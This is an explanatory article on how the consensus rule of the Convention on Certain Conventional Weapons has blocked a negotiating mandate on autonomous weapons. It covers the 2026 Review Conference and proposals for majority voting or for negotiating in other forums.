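# Proposals to change the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons so that autonomous weapons can be negotiated

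## How consensus works in the CCW and how it has blocked a negotiating mandate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons its member states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states meet in Geneva under the United Nations. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Most of the states taking part now want a treaty on these weapons, but negotiations have not begun because the CCW decides by consensus, which allows a single state to block them. Some governments and campaigners therefore propose changing the CCW's decision rule or negotiating in a forum that can decide by vote. Others defend consensus as necessary to keep the main military powers in the talks.

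### The convention, its protocols and the veto

The 1980 treaty is a framework, and its restrictions are set out in annexed protocols. Each protocol deals with one kind of weapon and binds only the parties that accept it. The five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol of 1995 has a reputation as a ban that came before anyone used the weapon. By May 2026 it had 111 parties, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the latest CCW conference, which leaves 17 CCW members outside the protocol.

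A government that wants no rules on autonomous weapons could let others write a protocol and decline to join it, but consensus also lets it block the protocol under the CCW altogether. It can object when the parties decide on a negotiating mandate (a formal decision instructing a body to negotiate a treaty or protocol, rather than just discuss one), and again when they decide whether to adopt the finished text. The parties have never agreed on a negotiating mandate for autonomous weapons.

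Under consensus, the chair puts a text to the room and declares it adopted without a vote if no state formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every state has to say yes, whereas under consensus a state can dislike a text, say so for the record and still let it through. Press accounts often confuse the two. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says all 128 parties need to agree, but strictly it is enough that none objects. The difference helps a reluctant government that wants to give way without endorsing the result. It doesn't help a majority facing a government that is willing to object, and "veto" is a fair word for what that government has. The Associated Press likewise reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that any single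 country can thwart an agreement, so any deal is likely to reflect a low common denominator.

Whatever its legal basis, the consensus practice seems to have become stricter over time. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold 2026), argues that consensus in the CCW has "shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Issar also argues that a state that can withhold agreement without consequence can obtain changes of wording in exchange for not objecting. The history of the autonomous weapons talks is largely one of such changes.

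### The mandates from 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as recorded in the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Review conferences are larger meetings that the parties hold about every five years, and they can decide on new protocols and mandates. The GGE is open to all parties and has met since 2017. Its official papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS).

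The expert group has never had a mandate to negotiate. In December 2021, the Sixth Review Conference asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022), which could be anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. The 2023 mandate went somewhat further, asking the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in CCW, 2025). "Instrument" implied a single document, but the added phrase left open whether it would be legally binding. In a speech reproduced in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch government called the wording "a carefully crafted formula". The mandate gave the group until the Seventh Review Conference, at the end of 2026, to report.

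The group's Dutch chair worked through successive drafts of a "rolling text", which by December 2025 described the weapons at issue as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The heading of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that nothing has reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". A state unhappy with one paragraph can therefore reopen another, so agreement on most of a text settles little until the last session.

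In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the draft rolling text. By September 2026, more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

That month the group held its last session under the mandate, and the draft text got shorter. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report, cites diplomats who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back it. The Washington Post later reported, citing three sources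 and documents it had reviewed, that the two governments had removed safeguards from the draft. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026), which relays the Post's story, mentions provisions on ethics and oversight.

The group adopted what remained of its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. According to 日本時事新聞, the report says that states should use such weapons only under a responsible chain of human command. They should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, keep the ability to switch the weapon off where feasible, and guard against biased data and operators' over-reliance on machines. Responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. The definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the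 attack chooses the specific target and the moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the group had only restated general principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and had agreed on no specific prohibition. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was not in the final version. The majority therefore entered the Review Conference with an agreed basis for negotiation that included little of what it wanted to negotiate.

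### The dispute over observers

The veto covers procedure as well as substance, because a CCW conference must adopt its agenda and rules of procedure, including rules on who may speak, by consensus. Russia has used this to contest the participation of observers, the organisations that attend without being parties.

Russia's objections over observers are aimed mainly at the European Union, which has been an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Because of these objections, the parties' annual meeting in November 2024 moved into informal mode. A year later the parties met in a shortened format, skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report*, a bulletin published by the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will.

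In the week before the 2026 Review Conference, the dispute stopped two smaller meetings, the annual conferences on the mines protocol and the explosive remnants protocol. Both ended without an agenda. Løvold, using UN recordings and transcripts, reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only in "a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop. Ireland, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would take powers away from the conference president. The United Kingdom and Panama also objected, as did the United States, which put it on the opposite side from Russia on this matter.

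When the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that week. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also dropped the preamble of their final declaration and could not carry out the formal review of the convention and its protocols. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document does not name any objecting state or give any reasons.

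Russia's objection to procedure did not stop the talks. According to Politico reporting cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the parties continued informally to get round the veto, and the EU and other observers were excluded.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Three proposals for a new mandate were circulating when the week began. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the expert group to negotiate a protocol within a year. A draft among the conference papers set a 2028 deadline for the same task. The United States had submitted a paper on 4 November proposing five more years of work towards a non-binding text, which states could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification. The table compares the three proposals with the eventual decision, with details from 日本時事新聞.

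| Text | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States' proposal | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
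| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Support for a binding outcome was broad. At the mid-point of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, published in The Jerusalem Post. Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swissinfo report that put it at nearly 100. The press figures may derive from the campaign's count, so they may not confirm it independently.

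The 98 states counted as supporting a binding instrument may include some that have not joined the CCW, since these can attend its meetings as observers. The count therefore does not show that 77 per cent of the CCW's 128 parties support one. It also depends on how the person counting reads each government's statement. Supporting a binding instrument is a looser commitment than supporting a particular mandate with a deadline, and only about a dozen states backed the one-year version.

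That last figure comes from Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which is also the fullest account of the closed-door talks. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. By Løvold's account, the 2028 draft had a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. Somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have brought back the verbs of the 2023 mandate. "Instrument or instruments" had appeared as a substitute for "protocol".

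On Friday afternoon a compromise text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Løvold writes that nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Overnight the majority made a series of concessions. The proposal changed first to a plain protocol, then to an instrument that would mix binding and voluntary provisions but carry "the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same sort of instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

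The press reports support the beginning and end of this sequence. They agree that the talks ran until after four on Saturday morning, that Russia was the main obstacle and that the final verb was "elaborate". Politico's report that France had called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts is consistent with the middle of the sequence. Løvold is the only source for the order of the drafts and when they appeared.

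### Who objected to what

Russia's known objections were to the agenda, to the observers and, by Løvold's account, to negotiation itself. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow agreement to any negotiations. The United States objected to binding law. It held that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, but it was prepared to work on a voluntary text. Løvold says both governments gradually weakened the draft during the week but attributes the refusals on the last night to Russia alone.

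Other military powers were closer to Washington's position than one might infer from the count of 98. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. In September, Le Poidevin had listed India and Turkey among supporters of the American view. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. China had abstained in October when a UN General Assembly committee voted to call for negotiations.

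It is therefore hard to say what would have happened if Russia had given way. One government's objection is enough to block consensus, so others that dislike a text can stay silent. The United States might have let a negotiating mandate through, or it might have objected itself. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria did not test this. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

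### The mandate that the parties adopted

The decision instructs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, working from the version of the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as adopted, the instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how to implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. The instrument's nature again remains open. In its report, the group must recommend a legal form and advise whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

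The new mandate takes the verb "elaborate" from the 2021 mandate and the noun "instrument" from the 2023 one. This is some progress, because the group will now draft the instrument itself rather than elements for one. It has two years to do so, compared with three under its last mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". A diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Elaborating a text may look much like negotiating one in practice, but the majority failed to get a commitment that the work would lead to a legally binding instrument.

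The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. The report is due at the parties' meeting in 2028. The group must adopt it by consensus, so any one party can keep a recommendation for a binding protocol out of it.

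## Changing the decision rule inside the CCW

One answer to the veto is to let the parties vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert 2021), a policy brief for a peace research institute in Hamburg, proposes that the parties still aim for consensus but let two-thirds of the CCW's members decide if they cannot reach it. Rosert prefers two-thirds to a simple majority because it shows wider agreement and departs less from what governments are used to.

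Campaigners were already talking of taking autonomous weapons to another forum, and Rosert spends much of the brief arguing against leaving. The CCW had already lost two issues, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, to treaties that willing states negotiated elsewhere. She thinks losing a third would make further failures more likely, since delegates who expect the forum to fail put less effort into it. She also argues that opponents of new rules change their positions gradually, over years of hearing the arguments, and that this would stop if supporters moved to another forum. She grants that consensus attracts participants, suggests that persuasion has taken place and makes compliance more likely. In the CCW, though, opponents have repeatedly used it to protect their military interests.

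Events since 2021 give little support to the point about persuasion. The American position hardened after twelve years of talks, and Russia would not accept even the verb "negotiate". Rosert also expected supporters to leave for another forum if negotiations did not start in 2021, but in November 2026 they were still at the talks in Geneva.

### What the treaty and the rules say

Rosert argues that consensus in the CCW is a tradition that no text requires. The word "consensus" does not appear in the Convention, which the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) reproduces in full. Under Article 8, which covers amendments, new protocols and review conferences, any party can propose a new protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General then notifies the other parties and must call a conference if "a majority, that shall not be less than eighteen" of the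 parties agree. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, so one government cannot stop the rest from convening a conference on autonomous weapons.

It is less clear what that conference could do over an objection. Under Article 8, new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", so it matters legally how states adopted the Convention in 1980. They did so on 10 October, at the end of a conference that 85 states had attended over two sessions. The paragraph on adoption in the conference's report mentions neither a vote nor consensus. According to Rosert, the delegates did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The absence of a vote later looked like agreement on substance.

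"In the same manner" could therefore mean "without a vote", which is how the parties have acted since. It could also mean that each conference settles its own procedure, as the 1980 conference had to. The UN Office of Legal Affairs considered the question in 1995 and, by Rosert's account, concluded that a procedure that resulted from a failure to decide sets no rule for later votes, and that the conference is free to choose a different one. That opinion carries weight but does not bind the parties, who interpret their own treaty.

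The rules of procedure don't settle the matter. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires the conference to "take decisions in accordance with Article 8". This extends Article 8 to everything a conference decides, including mandates for the expert group, which the article itself does not address. The rule refers to the whole article, including its provision for a majority decision on convening a conference, though Rosert takes it to refer to the clause on adopting new protocols. The 2006 rules never use the word "vote". They refer to motions "put to the Conference for decision" and leave open how the conference decides.

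When the Second Review Conference adopted its rules in 2001, its president made a statement about Rule 34 that a preparatory committee had recommended a year earlier. According to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), the statement affirms that the parties have "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". Defenders of consensus can cite this as a shared understanding of Article 8, since lawyers consider the parties' practice when they interpret a treaty. But the statement describes past conduct and does not commit the parties to consensus in future. There would also have been little need for it if Rule 34 plainly required consensus.

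Rosert's reading is therefore at least as good as the opposing one on the texts alone, but it is less clear how a majority would put it into effect.

### Whether a majority could impose the change

Rosert treats a change of voting rule as a procedural decision, for which a majority of the parties would be a quorum under Rule 18. A quorum is the number of participants who must be present before a meeting can decide anything. It would be 65 if all 128 parties took part, but Rule 18 does not specify how many of those 65 must agree. A conference can have its quorum and still decide by consensus, so Rule 18 alone does not let a majority change the voting rule.

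The rules on amendment and suspension raise the same difficulty. Rule 51 allows the conference to amend its rules on the recommendation of its General Committee, which consists of the president, ten vice-presidents and the officers of the other committees. Rule 52 allows it to suspend a rule for a stated purpose on 24 hours' notice. Both require "a decision of the Conference", which is governed by Rule 34 and therefore depends on Article 8 and its disputed phrase about manner. Rule 52 lets the conference waive the notice period "if no representative objects", but does not set that condition for the suspension itself. This detail favours Rosert's argument, because the drafters could have used the same words to give a single state a veto over suspension.

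The CCW has a precedent for suspending a rule. Its 2016 Review Conference suspended Rule 43, which deals with meeting records in the 2006 version, when it adopted its rules. Nothing suggests that anyone objected, so the precedent is of little use to a majority that wants to suspend a rule over a government's objection.

A majority might do better to act at the opening of a conference, before any rules are in force. The parties customarily adopt their rules by consensus too, but in November 2026 they never adopted any, so Rule 34 was not in force when they agreed the new mandate. Article 8 does not mention mandates. The parties still decided by consensus that week, out of habit or political choice, and no account of the conference mentions anyone calling for a vote.

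Once a conference has rules, the most likely way past an objection is a ruling by its president. Suppose a party proposes a two-thirds rule, Russia objects, and the president declares the proposal carried by a majority. Russia can appeal, but under Rule 20 the ruling "shall stand unless overruled by the Conference". If the conference decides appeals by majority, the supporters win. If it decides them by consensus, a single supporter can block the appeal, and the ruling stands.

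Russia could reasonably argue that under Rule 20 the president rules "in accordance with these rules", and that a president who announces a voting threshold not found in the rules is making a new rule. Announcing such a threshold would also take an unusually bold diplomat, and Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted that it seemed to have been difficult to find any delegation willing to chair the 2026 conference. In 2013, when three states objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty, delegations debated whether overwhelming support could count as consensus, and the president ruled that it could not (Ebo and Prizeman 2026, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*).

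A walkout would stop a vote only if at least half of the participating parties left, because the meeting would otherwise keep its quorum. Governments that left could not object during the meeting, but they could do damage later by treating the decision as void or refusing to pay their share of the conference's costs. They could also withdraw from the Convention, which Article 9 permits on a year's notice.

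The parties could instead write a voting rule into the Convention by amending Article 8. But amendments too must be adopted "in the same manner" as the Convention, and each state must then accept the change. In 2001 the parties amended Article 1 to extend the Convention to civil wars, and in 2016 they were still urging some members to accept the amendment. A similar delay would cause more trouble with a new decision rule, because some parties would be voting while others recognised only consensus.

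### Counting the votes

Rosert's rule would require 86 votes, which is two-thirds of 128, rounded up. The campaign's November count of 98 states is 12 more than that, but if 13 of them were not parties to the CCW, the remaining 85 would be one vote short. The roughly 70 states that were ready in September to negotiate on the draft text would not be enough.

Attendance also matters, because Rosert counts two-thirds of all members, not of those present. An absent or abstaining party has the same effect as one that votes no. The participants' list for the 2016 Review Conference names 89 parties. With that turnout and a threshold of 86, four governments together could block a decision.

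Ebo and Prizeman describe a formula that is easier to meet, used at review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If efforts at consensus fail, the president defers the matter for 48 hours. Two-thirds of the states "present and voting" can then decide, provided that they include at least a majority of the participating states. The two-thirds calculation excludes abstentions and absences. The table applies both thresholds to hypothetical votes among the CCW's 128 parties.

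| Hypothetical vote | Two-thirds of all parties | Two-thirds of those voting yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 98 yes, 10 no, 20 abstaining or absent | Passes (86 needed) | Passes (72 needed) |
| 85 yes, 10 no, 33 abstaining or absent | Fails (86 needed) | Passes (64 needed) |
| 70 yes, 20 no, 38 abstaining or absent | Fails (86 needed) | Passes (60 needed) |
| 70 yes, 40 no, 18 abstaining or absent | Fails (86 needed) | Fails (74 needed) |

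The difference would matter most for governments that dislike a mandate but do not want to vote against it. An abstention by China, like the one in the General Assembly committee in October, would count against a mandate under Rosert's rule but would not affect the threshold under a present-and-voting rule.

It is also unclear who could vote. Article 8 provides for "the full participation of all States represented at the conference" in agreeing new protocols, and requires that every state be invited to a special conference convened for that purpose. But the 2006 rules treat states outside the Convention as observers. If non-parties could vote on a protocol, the two-thirds threshold would no longer be 86 votes.

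States that have a voting rule may still not use it. The nuclear review conferences have never used theirs to adopt a decision. The UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms had a voting rule from 2001, but its members first used it at a conference in 2018, after two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition. They voted on those paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. In the CCW, a voting rule might mainly affect bargaining, since a government that others can outvote has more reason to settle.

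### Whom a protocol adopted by vote would bind

A protocol adopted over the objections of Russia or the United States would not bind either of them, because Article 4 lets each state choose which protocols to accept, as long as it accepts at least two when it joins the Convention. Under Article 5, a new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore pass with 86 votes and take effect with 20 members, none of them a major military power. Under Article 7, when a war involves a state that has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound toward one another.

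This weakens the objection that voting would impose law on unwilling governments. They would lose only the power to stop other states from making law for themselves under the CCW. It also weakens the case for reform, because the resulting treaty would have much the same members as one made elsewhere. Any extra benefit would have to come from the objectors staying in the room and continuing to hear the arguments, as Rosert hopes. It is doubtful that they would stay after losing a vote they considered illegal.

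### Smaller reforms

Ebo and Prizeman, who work at the UN's disarmament office but write in a personal capacity, expect consensus to remain the norm in disarmament and look for ways to loosen it rather than proposing a general voting rule.

One suggestion is to require consensus for substance but not for procedure. Under that rule, a majority in November 2026 could have settled the agenda and the observers' speaking rights on the first day, and the parties could have carried out their formal review with the EU present. The mandate would probably have been the same, because Russia's objection to "negotiate" was about substance, though supporters could have argued that a mandate only organises future work and is therefore procedural. Ebo and Prizeman add the condition that states can meaningfully distinguish substance from procedure, and a government about to lose a vote would surely dispute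 that the matter was procedural.

Different thresholds for different kinds of outcome might have achieved more, depending on where the parties drew the line. Ebo and Prizeman suggest keeping consensus for outcomes that entail "tangible national implementation" and allowing a lower threshold for political declarations and similar texts. A negotiating mandate doesn't require any government to change anything at home, and if it had fallen under the lower threshold, a majority could have adopted the draft that called for a protocol by 2028. The finished protocol might still have needed consensus, in which case the lower threshold would have delayed Russia's veto by two years. Ebo and Prizeman think flexible procedures could plausibly suit rules of humanitarian law better than limits on nuclear weapons, because those limits need the consent of the states that have the weapons. Autonomous weapons,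 at least as the CCW treats them, are a matter of humanitarian law.

Russia could also have let the stronger text through and dissociated itself from it, declaring itself not bound. Governments already do this. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four passages of a UN report on digital security, partly over references to gender. Russia and Belarus did the same with a voluntary framework on managing ammunition. If Russia had done so in November, and the United States had not objected in its place, the majority would have had its negotiating mandate. But the objector decides whether to dissociate, and in the CCW it can end the matter by objecting. Blocking the ammunition report would have gained Russia less, because the General Assembly could establish the framework by resolution, and later did so while Russia abstained. Ebo and Prizeman also warn that dissociation encourages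 states to pick the parts of an agreement they like.

The ammunition talks also changed the wording used to record a decision. Russia wanted the procedural report to say that there had been no consensus. After long negotiations, the report said that the group had adopted its text "without a vote" instead of the usual "by consensus". The phrase would suit the CCW, since states adopted the Convention itself without a vote and Article 8 calls for the same manner of adoption. In November, though, different wording would not have changed the outcome, because Russia was not prepared to let the stronger text pass.

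### Criticism of the veto by states

Several governments have publicly criticised the veto. At the 2021 Review Conference, opponents blocked an Irish proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons. Ireland said that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states", and Mexico said that blocking the proposal was "stripping the convention of its substance and relevance" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). During the 2024 talks on autonomous weapons, Panama complained that the parties could not "give preference to one very small group of states over the rest", according to Reaching Critical Will. Mexico went further that October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, saying that states could no longer view consensus as an "imperative" (quoted in Ebo and Prizeman). Mexico was speaking about disarmament bodies generally, and its sharpest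 criticism was of the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva.

No state appears to have formally proposed amending the CCW's decision rule. Ebo and Prizeman mention no such proposal in their survey of disarmament bodies. Human Rights Watch (2022) called for majority votes on both procedure and substance, but in a new process outside the CCW. The option of negotiating elsewhere may explain why so few governments have taken up the idea of changing the CCW's rule. A state willing to outvote Russia and the United States in Geneva must already accept a treaty without them, and it can pursue one elsewhere without first winning an argument about Article 8.

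## Negotiating outside the CCW: the General Assembly or a standalone treaty

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon that its members could not agree to ban, and each time they agreed on a treaty about a year and a half later. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, either at a conference of willing states or at one convened by the UN General Assembly. Either conference could adopt a text by vote. The resulting standalone treaty would be open to countries that have never joined the CCW.

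### The case for leaving

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, makes the fullest case for negotiating outside the CCW. It attributes the success of the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons to a shared purpose, majority voting, a firm deadline and the inclusion of smaller states and campaigners.

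The shared purpose came largely from controlling who took part. Governments had to sign a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997 before they could negotiate the final landmine text. Those that did not sign could only observe. Delegates could then spend their time on what the ban should cover, whereas CCW member states are still arguing about whether to have binding rules.

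Human Rights Watch recommends majority decisions on both procedure and substance. The earlier conferences used a simple majority for procedure and two-thirds for substance. Human Rights Watch argues that consensus is less equal than it looks, because a powerful state can object without much hesitation while a small one has to worry about alienating its allies. In the landmine negotiations, the two-thirds rule also protected the draft, since a government that wanted to weaken a paragraph needed a two-thirds majority to change it. In the CCW, a single state can block a paragraph by objecting to it.

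The three treaties took between seven and 15 months from launch to adoption. In 2022 Human Rights Watch complained that the CCW had no deadline. Its member states have since missed one, at the end of 2026, and set another for 2028. Deadlines evidently have little effect when a single government can block agreement until they pass.

The study covers only processes that produced treaties, so it cannot show how often leaving works. It also acknowledges that when negotiations depend on a shared purpose, uncommitted states stay away, though they may join later. But its forecast for the CCW has held up, as the parties have still not agreed to negotiate four years later.

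Some governments that want a treaty had told Human Rights Watch privately that starting a rival process would look like bad faith. Russia made a similar accusation in 2023, telling the General Assembly's First Committee that a resolution on autonomous weapons sought to "undermine what was created" under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Human Rights Watch replies that work in the CCW could continue alongside other negotiations. It also points to principles the CCW parties agreed in 2019, which call the convention "an appropriate framework" for the issue and so leave room for others. It responds to the worry that a treaty made outside the UN would lack standing by pointing out that the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties and convenes their meetings.

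A new forum could also broaden the scope of negotiations. Humanitarian law mostly governs how armies use weapons, but Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers their development and production.

### What Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross have asked for

Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition, but the coalition's advice before the Review Conference was more flexible about the forum. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), its August briefing, calls the exact route "less important than starting the process itself". The coalition's first choice was for the CCW parties to agree by consensus in November on a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Failing that, a majority of the parties could have a conference convened under Article 8, open to all states. If some governments still refused to take part, the others should go ahead without them, though the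 briefing does not say in which forum. It describes the First Committee as a place to declare support for negotiations and does not propose asking the General Assembly to convene them. The coalition considers one year enough for negotiations by any route.

No state appears to have made an Article 8 proposal at the November talks, although the route had more support than that might suggest. By the campaign's count, 66 CCW parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, one more than the majority required. But they said so before the September session cut the draft, and states ready to negotiate on a text might not agree to a conference that Russia and the United States oppose.

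The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty. On 5 October 2023, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for negotiations on "clear prohibitions and restrictions", to conclude by 2026. Computer Weekly quotes their argument that "setting clear international red lines will benefit all States". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres repeated the call in a video message to the Review Conference.

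The Red Cross does not appear to have taken a position on the forum or the voting rule. The 2023 appeal specifies an outcome and a year, and any of the routes could satisfy it. The choice of forum would still affect how much the Red Cross could participate. In the cluster munitions talks, it circulated legal analyses and proposed amendments. In the nuclear ban talks, which the General Assembly convened, it was excluded from the closed meetings that settled the final text.

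### A conference hosted by willing states

Any government can start a process of this kind. It invites other governments to a first meeting, where they endorse a short declaration stating the aim and a deadline. A core group drafts a treaty, revises it after regional meetings and holds a final conference, which adopts its own rules. No outside body has to approve any of this. Hosts and donors pay most of the cost, and they decide who may attend and on what terms.

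The landmine treaty, which Canada initiated, set the pattern for negotiating outside the CCW. The CCW's first Review Conference tightened the convention's mines protocol in 1996 but did not ban the weapon. That October, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, and at the close the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. After meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, about 120 states negotiated the final text in Oslo and adopted it on 18 September 1997. Their rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, but they never needed one. The United States took part and proposed a geographic exception and a right to make reservations. Human Rights Watch credits lobbying by campaigners with defeating these proposals, but the two-thirds rule must have helped, because the United States could not block the text alone.

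Norway did the same for cluster munitions. At the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, several states opposed negotiating a protocol on them, and on the last day Norway announced that it would start its own process. Forty-six states endorsed a declaration in Oslo the following February. The core group left bracketed alternative wordings out of its drafts, so weaker versions did not carry over from one meeting to the next. Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend, and the UN Development Programme helped run the scheme. The president could have put the whole treaty to a vote, but 107 states adopted it by acclamation in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

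A plausible core group of states already exists to lead negotiations on autonomous weapons. Austria, Ireland and Mexico helped lead the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban processes, and all three backed the November proposal for a CCW protocol within a year. It is less clear who would announce a date and find the money, as Canada and Norway did in earlier processes.

### A conference convened by the General Assembly

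Any UN member can start the Assembly route by submitting a draft resolution to the First Committee, which meets each autumn. The draft must provide for a conference and set its date and purpose. The committee can approve it by a simple majority of those voting yes or no. The draft then goes to the full Assembly, where the same majority is normally enough. However, the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", and opponents could try to have the conference treated as one.

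Either threshold looks attainable. If only the 98 states the campaign counted in November voted yes, it would take about 50 votes against to deny them a two-thirds majority. The major nuclear powers, except China and a few others, opposed the 2016 resolution convening talks on a nuclear weapons ban, but it drew only 38 votes against in committee.

The conference would be open to all 193 UN members, including more than 60 that have not joined the CCW. Its costs would normally come from the regular UN budget, so governments that opposed the conference would help pay for it. They would also have another chance to resist it, because the Assembly's budget committee, which usually works by consensus but can vote, has to consider the spending.

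Much depends on the decision rule the resolution sets, as the Assembly's last two weapons treaties show. The nuclear ban came out of conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, after which 127 states signed a pledge to work for a prohibition. In 2015, 138 states voted for a working group, and a year later 123 voted in the First Committee for a conference to negotiate the ban. The conference could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and in July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands cast the vote against, and under consensus it could have stopped the treaty by itself.

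The General Assembly required consensus in the negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, because the United States had made this a condition of its support. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft in March 2013. The treaty's supporters took the text back to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week.

| Treaty | Convened by | Rule for adopting the text | Result |
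|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Canada and other willing states | Two-thirds if agreement failed | Adopted without a vote |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Norway and other willing states | Two-thirds if agreement failed | Adopted by acclamation by 107 states |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | General Assembly | Consensus in the conference, then a majority in the Assembly | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions |
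| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | General Assembly | Two-thirds | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention |

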